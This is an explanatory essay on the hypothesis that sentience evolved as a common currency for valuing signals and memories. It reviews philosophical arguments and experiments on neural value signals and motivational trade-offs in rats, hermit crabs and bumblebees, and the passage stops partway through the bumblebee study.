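# Sentience as a Common Currency: Did Feeling Evolve to Value Signals and Memories?

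## What does the hypothesis claim?

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. One of many proposed explanations for why it evolved is that feelings serve as a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare things as different as an empty stomach and the smell of a predator. On this account, the ancestors of sentient animals could already sense damage, learn and remember, but nothing felt good or bad to them. Feeling evolved later, as a way to value what they sensed and remembered. The idea belongs to evolutionary biology, but philosophers have done much of the arguing over it, because it seems possible to weigh options without feeling anything.

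A wood mouse is at the mouth of its burrow on a January night. It has not eaten since the previous evening, and it is losing heat. Two nights ago it found beech nuts under a log ten metres away, and some may be left. The air smells of weasel. The mouse can run to the log, go back to its warm nest, or keep still, but it can do only one of these at a time. What determines which one it does?

When a mouse treads on a thorn, specialised receptors called nociceptors respond to the damage and the paw jerks back. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, and the term doesn't imply that anything hurts. Pain involves more than nociception. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) distinguishes a sensory part of pain, which places an injury somewhere on the body, from an affective part, which is how bad it feels. The two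 can occur separately. Some people with sepsis, for example, describe a sense of impending doom that has no location. Birch speculates that a shark with a serious wound on its body might feel something similar, since the little evidence there is suggests that sharks have nociceptors only in the head. The common-currency idea is about the affective part.

The badness of the pain is its valence. Valence is the goodness or badness of a state, and any state that has it, such as pain, hunger, fear or the pleasure of eating a beech nut, is an affective state. Philosophers disagree about whether valence must be felt, and Birch finds three views credible. Some philosophers think the pleasantness of the nut is a raw quality of the mouse's experience, which would make unfelt valence a contradiction in terms. Peter Carruthers thinks a state has positive valence when it represents something as good for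 the animal without using concepts, and such a representation could exist without any experience. Others treat valence as a kind of command, roughly "get more of this", and whether it could be unfelt depends on what exactly the command is about. So when someone writes that an animal is in an affective state, it is worth asking whether they mean a felt state or an unfelt one.

Sentience requires both experience and valence. An animal could conceivably have experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but it would not count as sentient in this sense. The definition does not require intelligence or a sense of self. A mouse's nervous system registers an empty gut and a falling skin temperature, and the mouse acts on them, whether or not it is sentient. If it is sentient, being hungry and cold also feels bad to it.

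Detection alone isn't enough for the mouse to decide what to do, though. Its nervous system also has to combine the smell, the cold, the state of the gut and the memory of the log in the control of one action, which is integration, and give some of these priority over others, which is valuation. A mouse with integration but no valuation would have the information it needed but couldn't choose. A common currency would help, because if hunger, cold and the danger from the weasel are all measured as amounts of one thing, the mouse can take the option with the best total. That one thing might be how the options feel, which would make this felt valuation. Or it might be some quantity in the nervous system that plays the same role without any experience, which is unfelt valuation. A pre-sentient ancestor of the mouse, for which nothing yet felt good or bad, could have had only the unfelt kind.

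### Where the hypothesis comes from

The hypothesis in its present form comes from a comment thread. Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim work on the Welfare Footprint Framework, a method that measures animal welfare as the time animals spend in pain or pleasure of different intensities. The method works within one species but is hard to apply across species, because nobody knows whether the worst pain a shrimp can have (if it has any) comes close to the worst human pain. Their Effective Altruism Forum post, *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT*, presented an experimental chatbot meant to help with this. When the user names a group of animals, the chatbot first classes sentience in that group as plausible, contested or not coherent, a step its designers call the sentience gate. Only after that step does it estimate how intense the animals' pain could plausibly get, on a scale anchored to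 human pain.

Alonso suggested in 2026 that pre-sentient ancestors may already have had nociception, memory, learning, integration and much other information processing before affective states began to help steer behaviour. In his account, these states gave the animal a "common currency" for valuing what it sensed and remembered, so that it could act on those values. He also thinks that the step from no feeling to some feeling is all-or-nothing, but one could accept the rest of the hypothesis without that. He was replying to a reader who had asked how evidence that comes in degrees could support a yes-or-no verdict on sentience. The reader had earlier objected that nobody can test for felt experience, and that it would be better to look only at what animals can do. Alonso had answered that an animal might avoid damage, learn and rank outcomes without anything feeling good or bad to it, so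 what it can do is evidence about its welfare rather than the welfare itself.

Alonso calls this a personal view and a hypothesis. The Welfare Footprint Framework prescribes no theory of sentience, and he warned against presenting the ideas in these posts as its official position. The core of the statement is two sentences long, and he attached no data to it. The lack of data doesn't count against the hypothesis, but the evidence has to come from people who were mostly working on something else.

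He and his co-author had already made part of the case at greater length in *When Feeling Is Worth It* (Alonso and Schuck-Paim, 2025). They grant that nociception, combined with a good enough control system, could let an animal avoid harm, learn in context-sensitive ways and regulate its behaviour sensibly without feeling anything. They therefore need to explain what felt pain adds. They suggest, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that felt valuation might save an animal effort by prioritising relevant information and cutting out useless or redundant actions.

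The hypothesis draws on much older ideas. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly were studying how an animal ranks competing needs. The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, cited them for the point that an animal must rank its needs somehow, and proposed that pleasure is the scale it uses. In 2023 the philosopher Walter Veit argued that consciousness originated in the need for such a scale, and Jeremy Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, replied that the scale need not be felt. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, examined cases in which an animal acts as if it were flexibly weighing a reward against a risk of injury.

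### Five claims in one

Alonso's two sentences contain at least five claims, and the evidence for one may do little for the next.

1. Nociception, memory, learning and integration existed before anything felt good or bad.
2. Animals came to need a common currency.
3. Animals have one.
4. The currency is felt.
5. Natural selection favoured the felt currency because it puts a value on signals and memories.

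Claim 4 depends on claim 3, because animals can't feel a currency they don't have, and claim 5 depends on claim 4. But showing that one of these claims is true doesn't show that the next one is. For example, finding a common scale of value in a mouse's brain wouldn't show that the mouse feels anything.

Claim 1 puts learning before feeling, so anyone who thinks that learning is itself a felt process has to reject it. Cameron Berg defends that view in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*. Learning needs an error signal that indicates whether the system is moving towards its goal or away from it, and Berg thinks this signed error is valence, so that what looks like optimisation to an observer is experience for the system itself. If Berg is right, the mouse's ancestors began to feel when they began to learn. Animals might still need a common currency, have one and feel it, but it would be false that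 feeling first arose in animals that could already learn.

The case for claim 2 starts from movement. As Pober puts Veit's argument, even a simple animal that moves around has to take account of where the food is, where the predators are and how bad it is to be somewhere cold or otherwise unfavourable. To rank two options that differ in all three respects, it first has to make the three comparable. This is plausible for the mouse, though animals also have other ways of organising their behaviour. David Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, describes the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats nearly any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them, because it releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. It doesn't seem to compare the value of a meal with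 the value of its brood. An animal with enough mechanisms like this might have little use for a common scale.

The slug also helps to clarify claim 3, because people use "common currency" in two senses. Spurrett calls a currency ultimate if it is a ranking that fits an animal's choices, whatever produces them, and proximal if it is a set of values that the animal's own decision process actually uses. An observer could accurately describe the slug as ranking its eggs above a meal even if nothing in the slug represents the value of either. Claim 3 has to be about a proximal currency, because a scale that an animal feels must be something going on in the animal, and orderly behaviour doesn't guarantee that.

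Even if claim 3 is true and the mouse's brain does use a common scale, that scale might not be felt. Spurrett's list of proximal currencies includes an ordinary chess program. The program works out a tree of positions that could follow from the present one, uses an algorithm to give each a value, and picks the move that leads to the best. It can compare losing a bishop with exposing its king because both change the same number, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when it loses the bishop. The mouse's brain might likewise give 6 points for the food, minus 3 for the cold and minus 8 for the weasel. The total for going out would be minus 5, and the mouse could stay in on that basis without feeling anything.

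Pober argues that the need to compare options is a good reason to expect some common currency, but that it leaves open whether the currency is conscious. A mouse differs from a chess program, and brains may be able to make such comparisons only by feeling. But that claim would need separate evidence, because the usefulness of a common scale doesn't establish it.

Claim 5 could fail even if the mouse feels hunger, cold and fear, and chooses by how they feel, because a trait can do a job today that it did not evolve to do. The physiologist Derek Denton, whom Birch cites, has suggested that bodily feelings such as thirst and breathlessness may be among the most ancient. The first feeling might have been something like breathlessness, favoured by selection because it made an animal drop everything and get to where it could breathe. Such a feeling would have overridden the animal's other needs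 without weighing them. Later descendants might then have used the same capacity to compare food with danger, so that feeling came to serve as a currency without having evolved as one. Biologists call such a change of job exaptation, and Alonso appeals to it in the same thread to explain how older structures could have taken on a new role when sentience began. A defender of claim 5 might reply that selection has kept feeling for the sake of valuation, whatever it was for at the start. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim and no longer about why sentience appeared.

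Chance might also have played a part. In the discussion under *When feeling is worth it*, a defender of the framework accepted that once a feeling is strong enough to work as an alarm, needless intensity could persist by drift, meaning random change that selection neither favours nor removes. He considered this a plausible alternative, but not the default explanation. He conceded it only for the intensity of feelings, not for their existence.

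Signals and memories may also get their value in different ways. The mouse can have a feeling about the smell of weasel while the smell is in the air. But it came across the beech nuts two nights ago and has presumably not been feeling good about them ever since, so something other than a current feeling must have held their value in the meantime. Pober thinks that reward learning does this. On this account, the brain stores a value for a stimulus or an action and corrects it by the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got, and it can do so unconsciously. Feeling may therefore help the mouse rank what it senses at the moment, while the brain stores the value of the log without the mouse feeling it.

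## Do animals need a common scale of value, and do brains have one?

The mouse can't go to the log and the nest at the same time. McFarland and Sibly built their 1975 argument on facts like this. They pointed out that a species' activities can always be sorted into ones that exclude one another. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* (2017) puts this more simply, saying that animals can't do more than one thing at a time. An animal that spends time on one activity misses the benefits of the others, which economists call an opportunity cost. When the mouse spends an hour in the nest, for example, it gives up the nuts it might have found in that hour.

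In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington argued that competing reflexes converge on a "final common path", where only one of them can gain control. Hunger, cold and the smell of weasel reach the mouse's brain by different routes, but they all have to act through the same legs. Some process has to settle which of them controls the legs, and to do that sensibly it has to take account of how urgent each one is. So the animal has to rank its needs, which requires making them comparable.

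Suppose the mouse has six needs: food, water, warmth, safety, sleep and a mate. If it compared them two at a time, it would need an exchange rate for each of the 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If it converted each need to a single scale, it would need only six conversions. The single scale is also easier to update. As the mouse gets hungrier, food becomes worth more relative to each of the other five needs, so five exchange rates have to change, but only one conversion.

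Separate exchange rates can also contradict each other. Suppose that one unit of food is worth two of warmth to the mouse, and one unit of warmth is worth three of safety. One unit of food should then be worth six of safety, but suppose the mouse treats it as worth only four. It could give up six units of safety for two of warmth, swap the warmth for one unit of food, and then swap the food for four units of safety. Every swap was fair by the mouse's own rates, yet it has lost two units of safety and gained nothing. Economists call someone who can be led through such a losing cycle a money pump. A mouse could go through the cycle without a trading partner, by leaving cover to get warm, leaving the warmth to feed, and leaving the food to hide. A single scale on which food is worth 6, warmth 3 and safety 1 prevents this, because all the rates come from the same three numbers.

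This is a good argument for consistency, but consistency doesn't require a scale. If the 15 exchange rates are consistent, six numbers can reproduce them all, and someone who watched the mouse long enough could work those numbers out. But the numbers need not exist anywhere in the mouse. Natural selection might have tuned the 15 rates separately, by removing mice whose rates led them in circles. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiard player who makes excellent shots as if he knew sophisticated geometry, although he may know none. The mouse might likewise choose as if it were consulting a scale, but that would not be enough to support claim 3, that animals have a common currency.

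Real animals aren't perfectly consistent either. Spurrett describes evidence that they value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to the delay before it arrives, so an animal can prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive. Given the right series of choices, such an animal will keep returning to options it has already given up. Natural selection evidently hasn't eliminated some of this inconsistency, so claim 2, that animals came to need a common currency, can't rest on the idea that inconsistent animals don't survive.

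### Choosing without a scale

The simplest alternative is a fixed order of priorities, which needs no exchange rates. But if the mouse always put predators before cold and cold before food, the faintest trace of weasel would keep it indoors even when it was starving. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has nevertheless suggested that a fairly fixed order is enough for most animals, because the signals an animal gets from its own body are reliable. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, thinks these signals are harder to interpret than this suggests. An animal has to work out even a need as simple as warmth from receptors spread unevenly over its skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors.

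Drives might also inhibit each other directly, so that the more active one wins. *Pleurobranchaea*, the sea slug that stops eating while it lays its eggs, has a one-way version of this. Mice seem to have a more flexible one. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (2019), male mice turned away from other mice and towards food as they got hungrier. Well-fed mice also lost interest in company when experimenters used light to activate their hunger neurons. This doesn't require a central table of values. But if the outcome depends on how strongly each drive is active, the drives are already comparable, and Spurrett accepts that drives of this kind may serve much the same function as representations of value. Mutual inhibition is therefore not as distinct from a common currency as it seems. It also has the same problem as exchange rates, since six drives that all inhibit one another need 15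 links.

Special-purpose rules are a more serious alternative to a common scale. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, which they find in patches. A wasp that leaves a patch too early abandons good hosts, and one that leaves too late wastes time it could have spent in a better patch. Biologists have described a simple rule that handles this well. The wasp arrives with a certain tendency to stay, which fades over time and, in some species, rises whenever the wasp lays an egg. The wasp leaves when the tendency falls to a threshold. Suppose the tendency starts at 10, falls by 1 every minute and rises by 4 with each egg, and the threshold is zero. The wasp leaves an empty patch after 10 minutes, and a patch where it lays three eggs after 22. It stays longer where there are more hosts, without comparing the patch with any other.

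But the rule is no use for anything else. If the wasp must choose between laying eggs and drinking, it needs a different rule, and it may need another for each new conflict. So an animal that faces only a few kinds of conflict can probably manage without a common scale, but having one might help an animal that faces many.

### When would a single scale be worth having?

Spurrett thinks selection will sometimes favour representations of value, but only under certain conditions. The animal must have body parts with more than one use. A car's airbag has only one use, so a sensor can trigger it without comparing anything, whereas a mouse uses its legs for almost everything it does. The world must also be complicated enough that simple cues don't reliably indicate what to do. Finally, the benefits must outweigh the resources needed to build and run the system, and evolution must be able to produce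 the system from the animal's existing design.

Where these conditions hold, the scale has to be more abstract than any of the things it compares. Calories, for example, are a good measure of how well an animal is doing when food is scarce, but not when the scarce thing is water or time.

Even then, Spurrett expects a common scale to cover only some of an animal's choices. An omnivore might rank its foods finely but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever the danger passes some threshold. The mouse could rank beech nuts above blackberries on a scale that doesn't include the weasel. Very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid, and trade-off experiments measure this sort of behaviour, but Spurrett points out that it doesn't establish that one system values everything the animal might do. In *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (2009), Spurrett had already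 rejected the strong form of the argument, on which options must have values on a common scale to compete at all.

That leaves a weaker form of claim 2. A common scale would have been useful to animals with versatile bodies and complicated lives, especially if they faced many kinds of conflict. The more kinds they faced, the more useful it would have been. This is a reason to expect that such scales evolved, but it doesn't prove that animals needed them. Veit acknowledges Spurrett as a major influence, but the value representations Spurrett describes are typically not conscious, unlike Veit's felt scale.

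### Rats that add up their rewards

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, make a stronger claim than Spurrett. They think an animal couldn't choose in an orderly way unless it represented the value of all competing options "on a single, common dimension". Their experiments are good evidence that rats have such a scale for at least some rewards, but they don't establish that orderly choice requires one.

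Each rat had an electrode in its lateral hypothalamus, where electrical stimulation can be so rewarding that a rat will miss its only meal of the day to get more. One tube delivered strong sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and another drained it from the stomach so that the rat didn't fill up. The rat chose between the two rewards by touching one of two empty spouts. One spout always triggered the same squirt of sugar, while the other triggered a train of electrical pulses, and the experimenters changed the number of pulses from trial to trial.

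The rat whose results are shown chose sugar almost every time when the train had few pulses, and chose the pulses when it had many. In between, at 34 and 38 pulses, it worked for the trains when there was no sugar on offer but gave them up when there was. A rat following a rule such as "take the pulses if there are more than 30" would have taken them in both cases, so this rat seems to have compared the pulses with the sugar.

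It could also add them. The rat valued a train of 43 pulses about as much as the sugar, so the experimenters offered the two together against pulses alone. Pulses alone had needed to reach 48 to draw the rat away from the sugar, but they had to reach 68 to draw it away from the combination. Shizgal and Conover point out that two things can be added only if they share the property being measured. You could weigh neutrons and electrons together, because both have mass, but you couldn't add them up with a voltmeter, because neutrons have no charge. Sugar and electrical pulses have little in common except that rats will work for them.

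Two further experiments suggest that an animal's needs enter the calculation by changing the value of the salt or sugar on offer. When a drug had left the rats short of sodium, they gave up pulses for salt water, which they didn't do when they had enough sodium. In the other experiment the researchers closed the stomach drain, and the rats took in about 30 millilitres of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. By the end, one rat no longer preferred sugar with pulses to the same pulses alone, and two others preferred the pulses alone. In both experiments the value of the pulses on their own hardly changed.

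Shizgal and Conover infer that the brain adjusts the value of each taste while it still distinguishes sweet from salty, so that a lack of salt makes salt more attractive but not sugar. It later reduces everything to one quantity, and the electrode acts at that stage. This would also explain why a crude burst of electricity can reward a rat without resembling food, since at that stage the brain registers only how much reward there is.

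This supports claim 3 better than orderly choices alone would, because the rat's choices depended on a sum as well as a ranking. But the experiment offered only things the rat wanted, with no threats such as predators or cold. A rat could add the value of sugar to that of pulses and still use a separate rule for danger. The experiment is weaker evidence for claim 2, because rats might be able to choose without a scale even though they use one.

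### Value signals in human and monkey brains

Imaging studies of people cover a wider range of goods. Spurrett summarises a 2012 review of these studies by the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, varied with how much money people won or lost, how much they expected, how likely they were to get it and how long they would have to wait. Researchers found similar correlations for food, drink, consumer goods, physical pain and social reputation. A later review, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), describes a study in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, varied with the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

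The same brain regions respond to the value of very different things, which would be surprising if the brain had no common scale. But a person offered a larger reward also pays more attention, gets more excited and prepares to act more vigorously, and any of these could produce some of the same activity.

Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values when they have to, but doubt that brains usually choose this way. They use "value" to mean an amount that an option has regardless of the alternatives. An early study of monkeys by Tremblay and Schultz examined the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes where many researchers think the brain represents such values. Neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like the result of a comparison than an input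 to one.

A defender of the common currency could reply that the brain has a scale but resets it to suit the options on offer. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, and using most of that range on rewards that aren't available would be wasteful. The mouse could still compare nuts with warmth tonight, which is all claim 3 requires. Hayden and Niv consider this reply but think it simpler to say that the neurons encode a preference.

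They also propose a test that would separate the two. If neurons encode amounts on a common scale, their response to two new offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. In 2021 they knew of no one who had tried this. Shizgal and Conover did the behavioural counterpart, and their rat combined its rewards, so it isn't obvious that the neurons would fail the test.

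If brains don't compute values, they need some other way to choose. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions give a monkey 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner strengthens actions that turn out better than expected and weakens the others, and it could end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would always take the third action, which is one of the two best choices. But the strengths would not show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

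People sometimes behave as if they had lost information in this way. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and which of two others brought a punishment less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one, although it could only harm them and the other sometimes brought a reward. This makes sense if they had learned to choose that option and avoid the other, but it is hard to explain if they had stored both values on one fixed scale. A scale that was reset for each pair could produce the same mistake, but people couldn't then use it to compare options from different situations, which is a large part of what a common currency is for.

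### Newer evidence

Sripada (2026) gives the most detailed reply to Hayden and Niv in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Sripada agrees that someone who has learned directly what to do need not compare values when choosing. But to learn it, they had to find out which actions turned out better, and the outcomes included unlike things such as food and safety. The learning process adds these up into a total and uses it to adjust what the learner will do next time. On this account, the common currency operates during learning, not during the choice.

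The mouse's earlier nights of food, cold and narrow escapes would all have gone into one running total, which would have shaped a habit of staying in when weasels are about. Tonight the mouse could act on that habit without comparing anything. Hayden and Niv come close to granting that there is such a total, since they accept that reward learning presupposes some common measure of reward. If Sripada is right, claim 3 could be true even of animals that never weigh their options at the moment of choice. But this depends on whether brains learn by adjusting behaviour to a running total like this, and Sripada acknowledges that there are competing theories.

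Sripada also concedes that people who use rules of thumb don't choose between their options by overall value. Someone looking for a flat might pick the cheapest and ignore everything else. Sripada's defence is that people learn which rules of thumb work in which situations, and that value guides this learning. Some experiments support this in humans, but that support doesn't carry over to the parasitoid wasp. If the wasp inherited its rule for leaving a patch, then natural selection produced the rule and the wasp never had to value anything.

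Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, holds that in humans and other primates this region represents the reward value of tastes, touches, textures and facial expressions. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reviews the evidence for this view, including older recordings from neurons that respond to a smell the animal has learned to connect with a particular juice. The response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Only the smell's value to the animal has changed, so these neurons can't simply be identifying the smell. But each of them might still represent the value of one kind of reward, without putting it on a common scale with others.

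A signal can also follow value without affecting what the animal does. Researchers test for an effect by interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex, and the results conflict. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from inactivating the medial part of the region, while Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that the region helps compare values. According to Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they already know from direct experience.

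One explanation is that the brain keeps its values in several places. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) also lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with any of these regions can change an animal's decisions. This counts against a single central register, but not necessarily against a common currency, since several regions could use the same scale. It would also fit Spurrett's patchwork, in which each region has its own partial scale. The recordings so far don't show whether the regions share a scale.

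Most human experiments also avoid the kind of conflict the mouse faces when it has to compare a beech nut with a weasel. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) found that the neural circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted how aroused and motivated they were, which suggests a connection between valuation and affect. But the incentive was money, which is already a common currency, so the brain doesn't have to supply one to compare winning five dollars with losing three. The paper recommends repeating the work with electric shocks, food and drink.

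## What do experiments on trade-offs show?

Researchers study how an animal compares a threat with a reward by exposing it to both. For example, a rat might have to cross a cold tunnel to reach its food. An animal makes a motivational trade-off when it flexibly gives up some of one good, or accepts some harm, to gain another good. Cabanac and his colleagues ran many such experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, hoping to show that animals choose by how their options feel.

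Cabanac's theory is that behaviour maximises pleasure minus displeasure. His chapter *What is sensation?* (1992) gives every sensation four dimensions: quality, intensity, duration and affectivity, his term for how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Cold and sweetness differ in quality, so an animal can't compare them directly. But it can compare them on the affective scale, which runs from distress through indifference to delight. On this theory, the wood mouse's total of minus 5 for going out would be a sum of pleasures and displeasures.

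Cabanac also guessed that sensory messages first became conscious because this helped animals make decisions without needing an endlessly complicated network of reflexes. Alonso's hypothesis is similar, but in Cabanac's account feeling took over from reflexes, while in Alonso's it joined a control system that could already learn and remember.

### The same warmth, pleasant or unpleasant

Cabanac found that how pleasant something feels depends on what the body needs. Moderate heat on the skin is pleasant to people whose bodies are too cold and unpleasant to people whose bodies are too hot, and cold on the skin has the opposite effect. Once the body is back at its normal temperature, both feel more or less neutral. Likewise, a flavour that is pleasant to a hungry person becomes neutral or unpleasant when they are full. In 1971 Cabanac named this effect alliesthesia. It gives the theory a way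 to take needs into account, because a need changes how good or bad things feel. Similarly, a shortage of sodium made Shizgal and Conover's rats value salt water more.

Cabanac then compared pleasure with behaviour. When experimenters told people to find the skin temperature that felt best, the people's body temperatures predicted what they chose. The equations for predicting these choices were practically the same as those that describe shivering and sweating, so seeking pleasure served the same goal as the body's automatic responses. In studies of eating, people tended to eat foods they rated as pleasant and avoid those they rated as unpleasant, and they ate more of a pleasant food after dieting.

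The temperature experiment is good evidence that pleasure follows bodily need, but weaker evidence that people maximise pleasure, because the experimenters had told them to look for it. The eating studies are better evidence that people maximise pleasure, but someone might rate a food as pleasant because they already want to eat it. Cabanac mentions that philosophers have long disagreed about whether pleasure is the motive for striving or its outcome, and a match between ratings and choices fits both views.

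A person can give both a rating and a choice, which could disagree, but an animal gives only a choice. Cabanac accepted this and used choice to measure pleasure in animals. But then the claim that a rat chooses what pleases it most can't be wrong. If the rat goes through the cold for food, the food is taken to have given more pleasure than the cold took away, and if it stays put, the food is taken not to have been worth it. The animal experiments can therefore show how a rat trades warmth for food, but the idea that it weighs them by pleasure comes from the human experiments, by analogy.

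The psychologist Kent Berridge (1991) narrowed the gap a little by testing whether hunger changes the response to a taste or only how people interpret and report their feelings. He gave rats sweet, bittersweet and plain water in five states of hunger or fullness and watched their facial and bodily reactions. Rats showed fewer positive reactions than normal when full and more after 48 hours without food, though 24 hours wasn't enough to make a difference. So the effect doesn't depend on human self-interpretation, and these reactions provide a second measurement in rats. But a rat's brain might value the sugar and produce these reactions without the rat enjoying it.

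### Cold tunnels and sweet water

In one of the early experiments that Brown and Birch describe, rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach their food. They ate larger meals less often, giving up their usual meal pattern to reduce their exposure to the cold. For example, a rat that needs 20 grams of food a day would have to make ten trips if it ate 2 grams at a time, but only four if it ate 5 grams.

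This shows that cold affects how rats eat, but gives little indication of how much food a given amount of cold is worth to them. A later experiment by Balasko and Cabanac came closer to measuring that. They deprived rats of water and then let them cross a tunnel to drink, varying both the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in the liquid. Each small increase in warmth or sweetness led the rats to drink a little more.

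Balasko and Cabanac could therefore draw a surface, with temperature along one side, sweetness along the other and the amount drunk as the height, and use it to predict how much a rat would drink at a combination they hadn't tried. The surface also gives an exchange rate between sweetness and temperature. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a rat drinks 8 millilitres when the tunnel is at 15 degrees and the liquid is slightly sweet, and also when the tunnel is at 5 degrees and the liquid is very sweet. The extra sweetness then makes up for the 10-degree drop in temperature.

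A rat could instead have drunk according to sweetness whenever the tunnel was above 10 degrees, and ignored sweetness below that. Much earlier studies of how electric shocks affect eating had found a similar pattern, in which one motive stopped mattering when the other reached a certain level. An animal can switch like this without working out how much of one thing makes up for the other. It only has to detect that a limit has been passed. A smooth trade-off is more informative because sweetness and temperature both continue to affect the rat's drinking, as one would expect if the rat were weighing them.

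The first reason for caution about this is that averages can make an abrupt switch look gradual. If ten rats each refused to enter the tunnel below a different temperature, the first at 14 degrees, the second at 13 and so on, the average amount drunk would fall steadily as the tunnel got colder, even though no rat was weighing anything. A smooth curve is evidence of weighing only if individual animals show it too. Measuring how much each animal drinks, as Balasko and Cabanac did, helps because an animal with a switch would drink either its usual amount or nothing.

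A simple rule can also produce a smooth trade-off. The parasitoid wasp's rule for leaving a patch implies a steady exchange rate between eggs and time, though the wasp never compares the value of the two. The rats' surface rules out a crude switch, but natural selection could have given rats a rule like "drink more when it's warm and when it's sweet".

Cabanac went much further and inferred that the rats were converting everything into feeling. In his view, the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept drinking as long as the whole experience felt good on balance. He based this on the smooth trade-offs and on the finding that rats never seem to get enough of certain kinds of brain stimulation, which suggested that the stimulation signals reward in general. The surface provides some support for a common scale, and the rats that added sugar to electrical pulses provide more,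 but neither experiment supports the claim that the scale is felt. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026), a review of how researchers infer suffering, makes a similar point about Cabanac's proposal.

Cabanac and his colleagues also found trade-offs in other animals, including iguanas that had to leave a warm place to get food. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a review comparing the two groups, lists experiments in which fish weighed avoiding electric shocks against getting food or staying close to a companion. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020), researchers have used trade-offs to measure how aversive rats find the gases that laboratories use to kill them, such as carbon dioxide. These experiments rank the gases by what a rat will give up to avoid them, and the ranking is useful in practice whether or not one accepts Cabanac's explanation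 of it.

### Crabs that give up their shells

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and can't easily do without one, because its abdomen is soft. It also has strong preferences about shells. The biologist Robert Elwood has shown that crabs consider a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, which they can judge by sight, touch or memory, depending on whether they are inside the shell or looking at it. They also consider how tired they are, how well a rival is likely to fight, and whether local predators crush shells or peel them open.

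Elwood and his colleague Mirjam Appel used these preferences to test whether a crab's response to an electric shock is only a reflex. A reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. They got crabs to move into shells that could deliver shocks to the abdomen. Some crabs had shells from a species that hermit crabs like, and others had shells from a species they like much less. The researchers started with a low voltage and slowly raised it, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025).

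The crabs first responded by shrugging or withdrawing into the shell, at the same voltage in both kinds of shell, but they left the less preferred shell at a lower voltage. If the preferred shell had simply protected crabs from the electricity, the first response would also have needed a higher voltage there. Since it didn't, the two groups seem to have detected the shock equally well but differed in how much of it they would tolerate. In a second experiment, every crab got ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shell.

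Elwood's group later added the smell of a predator to the water, and fewer crabs left their shells. It makes sense for a crab to tolerate more when a predator is nearby, because being without a shell is then more dangerous. For 24 hours after a shock, crabs were also more willing to investigate other shells and move into them, and some of their behaviour looked like tending a wound.

However, the experiments with two kinds of shell can't show how smooth the exchange is. A good shell and a bad one give only two points on the curve, which could fit either a gradual exchange or a switch. The crab might have one limit for shocks in a good shell and a lower one in a bad shell. Setting those limits would take some kind of valuation, but the crab wouldn't need to put the shock and the shell on a common scale each time. The smell of the predator might also simply inhibit leaving, as the sea slug's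 hormone inhibits eating.

Brown and Birch report that other laboratories have found similar trade-offs in hermit crabs, and that there is also evidence from other crab species. They warn that nobody has directly or extensively replicated some of the trade-off experiments, so relying heavily on any one of them would be a mistake.

### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

The crab can feel, or at least detect, the shock while it decides whether to stay. An animal that could make the trade-off in advance, from memory, would be more impressive. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) designed the experiment in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* to test whether bumblebees can do this.

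The researchers let one bee at a time into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. One pair stood on pink squares and the other on yellow, and the researchers swapped the colours between bees. Each bee first made 5 to 10 trips from the nest with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, it did the same again with the pads under the two feeders that always held 40% heated to 55 °C, which is hot enough to be harmful.

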